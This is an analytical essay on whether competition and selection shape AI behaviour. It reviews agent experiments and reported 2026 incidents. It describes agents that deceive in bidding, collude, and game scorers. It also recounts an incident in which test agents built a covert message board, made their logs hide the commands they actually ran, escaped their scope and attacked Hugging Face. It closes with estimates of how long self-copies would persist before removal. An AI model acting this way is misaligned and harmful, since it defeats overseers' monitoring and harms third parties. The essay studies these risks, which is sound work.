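Deployed models and emulations differ most in how much they depend on human upkeep. Deployed models currently need people for electricity, repairs and new hardware, so h_A is small and restoration can reward good behaviour. Emulations would include engineers and electricians who, with suitable robots, could repair their own machines. An emulation lineage might therefore start well above the level of independence at which selection stops favouring service to biological humans. After a shock, selection could still favour lineages that helped whoever did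 the repairs, but the repairers might be other emulations. Any early goodwill towards people would have to come from the emulations' human values.

Eicher's main result doesn't depend on the substrate, so it applies to brain emulations too. Shulman's plan to make new emulations from the copies that passed his loyalty tests was also selection by evaluation. His confidence in those tests amounts to assuming a correlation close to one between test results and actual loyalty. If the correlation were much lower, his superorganisms could accumulate copies that only seemed loyal.

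Harris's model applies to language models that help write their successors, but not to Hanson's emulations, which nobody would know how to redesign. It would also apply to the later minds Bostrom imagined, once engineers could take them apart and rebuild them.

### The missing numbers

The formulas cannot be used to predict which outcome will occur, because nobody knows what values to put into them. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. The probability of a shock ranged from 0.1% to 5% per cycle, service used 2% to 50% of an instance's resources, and the aligned share that people needed ranged from 10% to 90%. AIs could not restore themselves and received no rewards in normal periods.

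Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of the combinations. When Lo and Zhao made any one of four sets of assumptions more favourable, the figure rose to between 5.5% and 20.1%. When they made all four more favourable, it rose to 99.7%. They warn that none of these percentages is a probability of human survival, because the result depends heavily on the chosen ranges.

Two of the fixed assumptions also affect the results. If people also rewarded the AIs they favoured in normal periods, with an extra 20% of their usual growth, 36.4% of combinations passed instead of 2.4%. This is the effect Cowen had in mind, and it can be large because normal periods are much more common than shocks. But if AIs could restore themselves even a tenth as well as people could restore them, selection favoured no alignment at all in 95% of combinations.

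The time needed is also uncertain. In three simulated cases, populations took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to the favoured share, or 12 to 45 human generations at fifty cycles each. Selection is slow near the optimum because neighbouring lineages do almost equally well. In the worked example, a lineage that is 30% aligned grows at 0.369 and the best mix at 0.371. A wholly self-directed lineage is much further behind. A rival with the best mix that starts at 1% of the population gains on the self-directed lineage only in shocks, but would still overtake it after 22 to 37 cycles on average. The model is therefore more informative about which extremes disappear within a few decades than about the exact mix that remains.

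The probability of a shock may be the hardest value to estimate. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures severe enough to eliminate every instance that people did not restore. Researchers could estimate targeting accuracy more easily by checking which models companies keep running after users discover a fault. But they would first have to agree on which models should have been kept.

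## Experiments with competing language-model agents

Shulman could estimate what a superorganism would gain by deleting its tired copies, but had no emulations to experiment on. Language models have made it cheap to test the argument on a small scale. A researcher can start a dozen agents (language models that a program calls repeatedly to make decisions), let them compete, and pass the winners' instructions to new agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) paid $10.21 for a ten-generation run with the most expensive of their three models and $0.09 for one with the cheapest.

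Such experiments can also surprise the people who run them, because a language model's traits are already linked in ways that nobody has completely listed. In simulations without language models, the modeller decides how one trait relates to another.

Competition can change agents' behavior in several ways, and researchers often call all of them evolution. If a company's sales agents mislead customers more often this year than last, the company may have dropped its honest agents and copied the misleading ones, which is selection among agents. It may instead have trained the underlying model on the pitches that sold best, or let each agent rewrite its own instructions after losing a sale. These changes could look the same to customers, but a selection argument is about systems that leave more copies than their rivals, so only experiments in which some agents are copied more than others test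 it directly.

Eliminating the losing agents is not enough to produce selection either. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents in a simulated world where food was scarce, and at most four survived any game. But each game started afresh, with no strategies carried over, so the deaths could not affect how later agents behaved.

### A market for arithmetic

The most direct test is a simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built in 2026, in which only the prompts were inherited. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents answered the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

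In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time and lost about 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. The other market had no fine for errors, but agents paid one unit for each token (a piece of the text that a language model produces). They broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and at the start they averaged 309.

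When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement started with 1,000 units and a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same language model first rewrote that prompt "with variation". The comparison group had no money, and each round the program removed two agents at random and gave their replacements prompts copied from random survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

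| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The fall to 10% is striking because nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Claude gets sums like these right mostly when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the group with random removal (0.78), so selection did not create the link. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. Charging for tokens removed the agents that wrote out the steps, so accuracy fell.

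The surviving prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. When agents were fined for errors, late prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when tokens cost money.

None of this could have been scheming. An agent that schemes misleads people to gain something, so it must have some idea of what it stands to gain. These agents had no feedback or memory, and neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew how the market paid them. There was no hidden motive to find, but checking the agents' sums would have revealed the problem at once.

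Customers in the token market did not check the agents' arithmetic and paid full price for any number. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that bad agents are less likely to succeed where customers verify the work, but point out that in some fields customers cannot or do not. The experiment therefore fits the earlier distinction between products that buyers can judge quickly and products that they can't. It also shows that agents can get worse in a respect that no one checks, even if being worse brings no advantage in itself.

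### Was it selection or the rewriting?

Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in the group where the program removed agents at random. Removal there didn't depend on success, so the most likely cause, other than chance, is the rewriting of the prompts. If a language model tends to add detail when it varies a short prompt, and the detail leads agents to work more carefully, accuracy will drift upward. This would be mutation bias, a tendency for new variants to differ from their parents in one direction.

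The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study (p = 0.117). But a test with only ten runs can easily miss a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out some bias. They therefore compared each market with the random group as well as with its own starting point. In the market where tokens cost money, final accuracy and token use were both significantly lower than in the random group. In the market where errors brought fines, final accuracy was significantly higher, but token use, which rose to 443 tokens, did not differ significantly from the random group's 383.

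The evidence for selection is strongest in the token market, where accuracy ended 57 percentage points below the random group's even though selection had to overcome whatever bias there was. It is harder to tell how much selection contributed to the rise to 94% in the market with fines, because the random group rose about half as far without selection. That comparison may exaggerate the contribution of rewriting, however, because the random group replaced agents more than twice as often (2 per round against 0.74) and so had its prompts rewritten more.

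The family trees show the same pattern. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the random group.

### Cooperation across generations

In the earlier study, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether agents would learn to help each other. Twelve agents played the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each player does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from its own generosity only through its reputation.

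Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations, five times with each of three models. After twelve rounds in each generation, the richest half of the agents survived and six new agents joined them. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and wrote its own.

Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined slightly with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable growth with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with Claude, cooperation increased substantially in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of at least 50% of its resources per donation. In the other two, the figures were 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society has to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are limited evidence for this.

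Another version of the experiment let agents spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of another agent's. Human groups often cooperate better when they can punish free riders. With this option, societies of Claude agents grew richer on average, but Gemini agents used it in 14% of their encounters and made everyone poorer.

These results count against a simple reading of Hendrycks, that competition always rewards selfishness. In Claude's best run, the surviving agents became more generous in six of the generations. But the experiment mixes selection with planning, because the instructions told every agent to maximise its resources and said that the best-performing half would survive. An agent could therefore work out a good strategy before any selection had taken place.

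Mutation bias is a further difficulty. If Claude tends to write a slightly more generous strategy than the successful ones it reads, donations would rise in every generation even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed signs of this: new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. They said that settling the question would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Pilgrim and colleagues included their group with random removal partly because of this gap, but that group measures the bias only in their own experiment and cannot correct the earlier one.

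### Models that train their own offspring

In both experiments, each generation passes a paragraph of text to the next, while the underlying model stays the same. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made the models themselves reproduce. Each model has at most about 1.2 million parameters, which is small enough to train a new one in every generation.

The inherited part is a computer program of about 1,800 characters, which Hintze calls the genome. A parent model writes it out from memory when given the prompt "Let there be life!" The surrounding system runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to reproduce the same program. Randomness in a model's word selection sometimes introduces errors into the copy, and these errors are the mutations.

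In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. Every mistake in the others broke the program. To see whether harmless mistakes are inherited, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer ignores. A mistake in a comment then appeared in all 20 of the mutant's offspring and in all 20 offspring of one of them. In further experiments, selection improved these replicators, while the parts of the genome it did not act on drifted.

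Hintze's work suggests that accurate copying can hold evolution back. A model that copies its own weights produces no variation, so it can spread but not adapt. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates, because most mutations are harmful, and a language model could lower its own rate to zero. When Hintze let models mutate their weights directly, the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

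Large models cannot yet reproduce in this way. Hintze used the output of a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters, one of the smallest available, to train a child model. This took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. However, large models can write tiny replicators. Five of nine flagship models wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced.

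### Training on what wins an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition that acts through training. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. They then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

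The trained models did somewhat better with simulated audiences. After training with the second method, Qwen's posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's sales pitches beat the original's 55.9% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for misconduct and flagged the following percentages before and after training with the second method.

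| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material that wasn't in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, so more than 95% still contained none.

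The link between winning and misleading is less consistent than El and Zou's title suggests. After training, Qwen's sales pitches were preferred to the originals only 50.5% of the time, but they misrepresented products more often. Llama's posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation. Because the main comparison is between each trained model and its original, some of the change may come from the extra training itself. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen versions would help separate that effect from the effect of selection, as random removal did in the arithmetic market.

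El and Zou discarded messages rather than models, so they began with one model and ended with an altered version of it. No lineage of models outgrew another. Their experiment therefore bears more on Christiano's worry about what training keeps than on Hendrycks's worry about which products spread. A company that trained on customers' choices in this way would change every instance of its model at once, without waiting for a better variant to replace the others.

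### Agents that revise themselves

In other experiments, an agent changes in response to its own experience. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up 50 contests in which agents bid for a contract. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. An auditor, also played by GPT-4o, saw everything and counted the falsehoods. After a contest, the agent reflected on how it had gone and rewrote its own instructions.

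The six models won far more often after this revision. When nobody had mentioned deception, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. Agents also made deceptive claims in a larger share of their turns. For example, the share rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok 4.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Their design cannot establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of strategies competed over time. Deception also did not emerge from the process, since the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests before any revision. Revision increased deception, but wins rose much more, probably in part because the agents' salesmanship also improved.

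The comparison with honesty-guided revision is also hard to interpret. When Ying and colleagues told agents to revise towards truthful strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest. It and Kimi K2 made deceptive claims in fewer turns than after unguided revision, only about 40%, but the number of separate deceptive claims per contest rose from fewer than four to more than five. No winner had to do the work it had promised, so false claims had no later consequences.

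Agents can also change without rewriting anything, because their instructions include a growing record of past results. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematics problems and a calculating tool. Agents lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They gained 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Some versions of the model had received extra training to use the tool.

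As the record of easy problems grew, the agents used the tool less often on hard ones. One specially trained version went from using it on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Han and colleagues describe such changes as a drift towards self-interest, but this one reduced the agent's own reward. Its average reward on a hard problem fell from about 2.47 units (5 × 0.592, minus average costs of 0.49) to 1.97, because it had carried over a habit from easy problems.

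Self-interest fits the results of their other main experiment better. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore paid on average if the chance of success was better than even, and agents could judge that chance from everyone's earlier choices. When success required only two or four colluders, collusion spread over the three rounds, even among models that Han and colleagues had trained against it. In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged the others and collusion nearly disappeared.

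In this game a behaviour spread by imitation, although no agent died or had offspring. This resembles the cultural inheritance Lewontin allowed for, and a selection argument could treat the behaviour as what multiplies. But Han and colleagues did not test that interpretation, and the behaviour could spread without selection because each agent could work out for itself whether colluding would benefit it.

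Training worked better in a third game, in which one group bargained to raise a number and the other to lower it. Over six rounds, ordinary models increasingly moved against their own side, while a model that Han and colleagues had trained to keep to its role rarely did.

### From toy markets to real ones

The researchers set the rules for success in all of these experiments. The experiments on selection are therefore breeder scenarios, and they show what a given rule does to a population of agents but not which rules real markets follow. The rules were also severe. An average agent in the arithmetic market faced bankruptcy within five rounds, so 25 rounds were enough. With the 10% advantage in the two-variant calculation, a rare variant needed 48 cycles to become as common as the other. Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of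 rounds in a pilot.

Even so, the token market had not stabilized after 25 rounds. Its agents still used 160 tokens per answer, so the average agent was losing 60 units a round and there was still selection pressure to use fewer tokens. Nobody knows whether accuracy would have stayed at 10% in later rounds, or whether some rewording would eventually have produced a short method that worked.

Using only one model may matter more. The link between brevity and error is a property of Claude Sonnet 4.6 working without a calculator. In a real market, a competitor could offer an agent that uses a calculator and is both cheap and accurate. Selection would then favour that agent, and the link would disappear. It is not known how often real competitors could avoid an unwanted correlation this way, but doing so is probably harder for qualities such as candour or caution than for multiplication.

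Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and tokens. Their averages can be used to estimate roughly how often customers in such a market would need to check answers. Careful agents used 443 tokens per answer and were wrong 6% of the time, while silent agents used 160 and were wrong 90% of the time. At one unit per token, a careful answer costs 283 units more, but it would save an average of 420 units in fines if customers checked every answer. Careful agents would therefore do better than silent ones only if customers checked at least two answers in three. If the fine were ten times as large, checking one in fifteen would be enough.

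## What deployed models and their makers have done so far

The market for language models has existed since late 2022, and no single researcher or company sets its rules. Its history is relevant to each premise of the newer selection argument, but it is harder to interpret than an experiment because there is no comparison market and outsiders learn about companies' internal decisions mostly from the companies themselves.

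### How long a model lasts

No model now leads for long. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark results, GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The figures overstate competition between companies because they count every change of leading model, even when both models come from the same company. GPT-5 took the lead from o3-pro in August 2025 and lost it to GPT-5 Pro 61 days later, and all three are OpenAI models. The figures also count any increase in score as a change of leader, however small. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, although the uncertainty range for each is at least nine points wide. Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes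 would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

A lead on benchmarks also doesn't measure fitness, which depends on the number of copies. A cheap older model may run in many more instances than the current leader, but companies rarely publish instance counts. The ranking does show how often companies release a better model. In every case people decided to train the new model and sell it, which makes this a breeder scenario.

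Fast replacement leaves customers little time to influence the next model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, on 23 April. If GPT-5.5 took three months to train, as Chan and colleagues say large models can, its training began before anyone could buy GPT-5.4. Customers' reactions could then affect only the last stages of GPT-5.5's training, or a later model. Selection by customers therefore probably has a cycle longer than seven weeks. Even with a seven-week cycle, a trait with a 10% advantage would need about six and a half years to grow from 1% of the population to half, by the earlier calculation. Deliberate choice is likely to spread a trait faster, because engineers who notice that customers like it can put it into every instance of the next model at once.

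Companies can stop selling their own models, but they cannot recall weights they have published. Models with published weights therefore come closest to having lineages that no single owner controls.

Epoch AI estimates that the best public models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Developers of the public models may have trained them on a closed model's outputs, or may have found similar methods independently. Either would produce a short lag, but only training on outputs would pass on a closed model's habits along with its abilities, so the lag can't be used to measure how much public models inherit from closed ones.

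### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI's GPT-4o provides the best-known evidence that customers' approval can change a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising foolish or dangerous plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In its account of the episode that May, OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

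Hendrycks had predicted this, and the flattering version did well in each comparison OpenAI relied on, including one with real users. But the episode supports Boudry and Friederich too, because OpenAI removed the fault within days of the public noticing it. The flattery was crude enough to be obvious from screenshots. A version that was only slightly too agreeable might have passed the same tests and stayed in use, and one episode cannot show how often that happens.

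A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o had proved hard to remove because users were emotionally attached to it, not for the practical reasons that Hendrycks stressed. Their objections were enough to bring it back, so the model did not need to have goals or resist removal itself.

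OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, then retired it in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers could choose it. Even so, OpenAI could retire a model that some customers loved once most customers had switched to other models.

GPT-4o's manner may have survived more in its successors than in GPT-4o itself. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Customers rewarded the manner and engineers reproduced it in new models, so it could outlast GPT-4o's weights. Hendrycks calls this loose kind of inheritance retention. Testing the successors specifically for flattery would be necessary to learn whether they inherited it along with the warmth.

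### Does competition force companies' hands?

Hendrycks's argument also requires that competition push companies to give up precautions, the same problem Bostrom's careful country faced. Anthropic's safety policy supports this part of the argument. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

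The policy change shows that Anthropic, a company known for caution, treats its rivals' position as a reason not to stop. But the change was to a promise, and it is not evidence that Anthropic went on to train or sell a model that the old policy would have blocked.

Six months later OpenAI moved in the other direction. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason, early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules class as critical.

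In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted on 1 October, after barring internet access and fixing flaws that its own teams of AI agents had found while trying to break out. OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new rules under which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers. The company accepted that these requirements slow releases.

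These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim, that no company in a race can stop. They are weaker evidence about whether competition erodes precautions over the years. The September pause lasted a month at most. A company at the frontier could stop for about four months before the best public models caught up with its current one, if everyone else continued at the same pace. It would have much less time before a closed rival overtook it, since the lead typically changes hands after seven weeks. Companies may be able to take short pauses without losing their position, but not a long one.

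OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. During the summer its agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Pausing protects a company in that position, whatever it thinks about the public interest. The failure was also visible, as in Boudry and Friederich's example of air travel, so the case is less informative about slow harms that nobody traces back to a model.

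Outside checks have been useful but incomplete. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Hendrycks's claim will get a better test if a rival without such requirements pulls clearly ahead. If OpenAI then keeps its safety reviews and loses customers, competition will be selecting among companies, much as Bostrom feared it would among countries. If OpenAI relaxes the reviews, competition will have changed its conduct directly. Neither has to happen, because customers may prefer a supplier whose agents do not break into other people's systems.

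In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Amodei left slowing down to later coordination. A company that slows down alone could fall behind its competitors, while admitting evaluators means giving up some privacy.

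On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, names no supervising agency, and does not specify what the auditors must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump himself called the approach "self-policing".

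On 3 December, the signatories and the government added deadlines to the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. None of these deadlines had passed when the parties met, so the accord is so far evidence only of what the companies have promised.

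If the companies keep these promises, none of the six will gain an advantage over the others by skipping audits. This is, on a very small scale, the kind of coordination Bostrom thought necessary. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone trains models, and it does not bind companies outside the group. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish the weights of some of the strongest public models, did not sign.

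### Many instances acting together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in bears on whether many instances of one model would act as a group, a question left open by Shulman's argument. The main sources are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

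OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there by creating folders whose names other agents could read.

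More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also reproduced one of the exploits, so agents from different lineages cooperated.

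The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked. They had already discovered how to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Some agents took risks for the group. For example, several volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether the system would replace it with an easier version that other agents had prepared. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its own task. This looks like the behaviour of one of Shulman's superorganisms.

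The sacrifice was often small, however. Recruiting agents looked for others that had little of their budget left, or that had already seen their flag and so believed they could no longer pass. These agents thought they had nothing to lose. Agents with impossible tasks also all needed a general way to fool the scorer, so they could have had a reason to cooperate without being related or sharing any deeper loyalty.

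A shared problem only partly explains what the agents did. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly. Still, the group was far from united, and agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

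The incident therefore supports Shulman's picture of instances of a model dividing up work, following a coordinator and giving up their own chances for a group, without specific training to be loyal to it. It gives weaker support to the idea that they would share a goal, because the agents' common goal came largely from the test they were all taking. The same instances working for customers with opposing interests might not have found one. The incident is also a practical example of shared weights producing a shared fault, since hundreds of agents went along with something that many of them had recognised as out of bounds.

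The fault seems to have come from training. OpenAI believes that agents learned to collaborate in exercises that allowed it and then did so where it was forbidden. The company re-examined a training run that had contributed to the unreleased model and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. The training had rewarded some of these attempts. This fits Christiano's account of training, but the evidence is a trend in one run, and OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed.

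METR's findings have limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not run the unreleased model themselves, and its training was outside their remit. The agents they studied were working under reduced safeguards on tasks that pushed them towards cheating, so the share that joined in does not show how often customers' agents would do the same.

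### What multiplied and what did not

The group on the message board grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and some of them found the board. When many of the runs ended early on 12 July, the attack lost its main coordinators and activity dropped. OpenAI later quarantined the model's weights. At each point the company still controlled how many instances existed, even while it could not control what they did.

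Agents did copy one another's techniques. Several agents worked out how to make their records show one command while the computer ran another. They improved the method in stages, packaged it, and posted it for others to use. About 7% of the agents METR studied used it at least once. The method varied and agents could copy it, so it met two of Lewontin's conditions. Showing selection would also require evidence that the better versions spread because they were better, which METR did not set out to measure.

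A population of techniques can evolve through this kind of inheritance only if the messages last, and those on an earlier board did not. Agents had left messages in the same store since May, and OpenAI erased them when it rebuilt the store after an outage at the start of July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages and started again. Deleting the messages removed what the earlier agents had learned, but the tendency to look for such a channel was still in the weights. To stop agents from rebuilding a board, OpenAI would have to change the model or close every channel.

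Self-copying is closer to what the ecosystem scenario requires, and in the controlled tests that Müller and colleagues cite, AI agents have copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other machines. But a single successful copy is a long way from a growing population. What matters is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it:

R = copies made per day × days before removal

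If R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is below one, the population dies out, however capable its members are. Suppose an escaped agent makes one new copy a week. Hugging Face cut off the July intruders about two days after they first ran code on its servers. If every copy were removed that quickly, R would be 2/7, or about 0.3, and a thousand copies would dwindle to about two in five generations. OpenAI's security alert came eleven days after agents had rebuilt their message board. If removal took eleven days, R would be about 1.6, and one copy would have about 90 descendants in the tenth generation.

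The example is not a forecast, because its copying rate is invented and neither company was looking for hidden copies. It does show why a demonstration of copying doesn't settle the main question. A test that places an agent on a prepared network measures whether it can copy itself there, but not how long the copy would last if people wanted to remove it. Natural selection would also require the copies to vary.

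Computer worms and viruses are the longest-running example of software that spreads against computer owners' wishes. In reply to a reader, Boudry calls them a natural experiment. They have circulated since the 1980s, some of them alter their own code to avoid detection, and they have billions of machines to attack. They have not taken over the internet, because an industry works to find and remove them. The reader had pointed out that an AI would also have to steal a great deal of computing power without anybody noticing.

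The second point is strong for large models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and running them at the other end would require expensive specialised chips. A typical worm is tiny and runs on ordinary machines. But an escaped agent could spread without its weights, as a small program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere, paid for with a stolen account. Such a program could be as portable as a worm, but whoever ran the model could stop it by closing the account, unless the weights were public.

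The history of worms is less reassuring about adaptation. A virus that scrambles its own code looks different but gains no new abilities, and a human generally has to program any new way for it to break into computers. The agents in July on their own found previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's software. Copies that could do this would adapt much faster than worms do, although defenders can use similar agents to find the weaknesses first, as OpenAI did in September.

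The arms race with computer worms and viruses hasn't ended either. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry himself observes that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. A permanent contest is tolerable when the typical infection steals passwords or locks files. How tolerable it would be with self-copying agents depends on what each agent could do before someone removed it.
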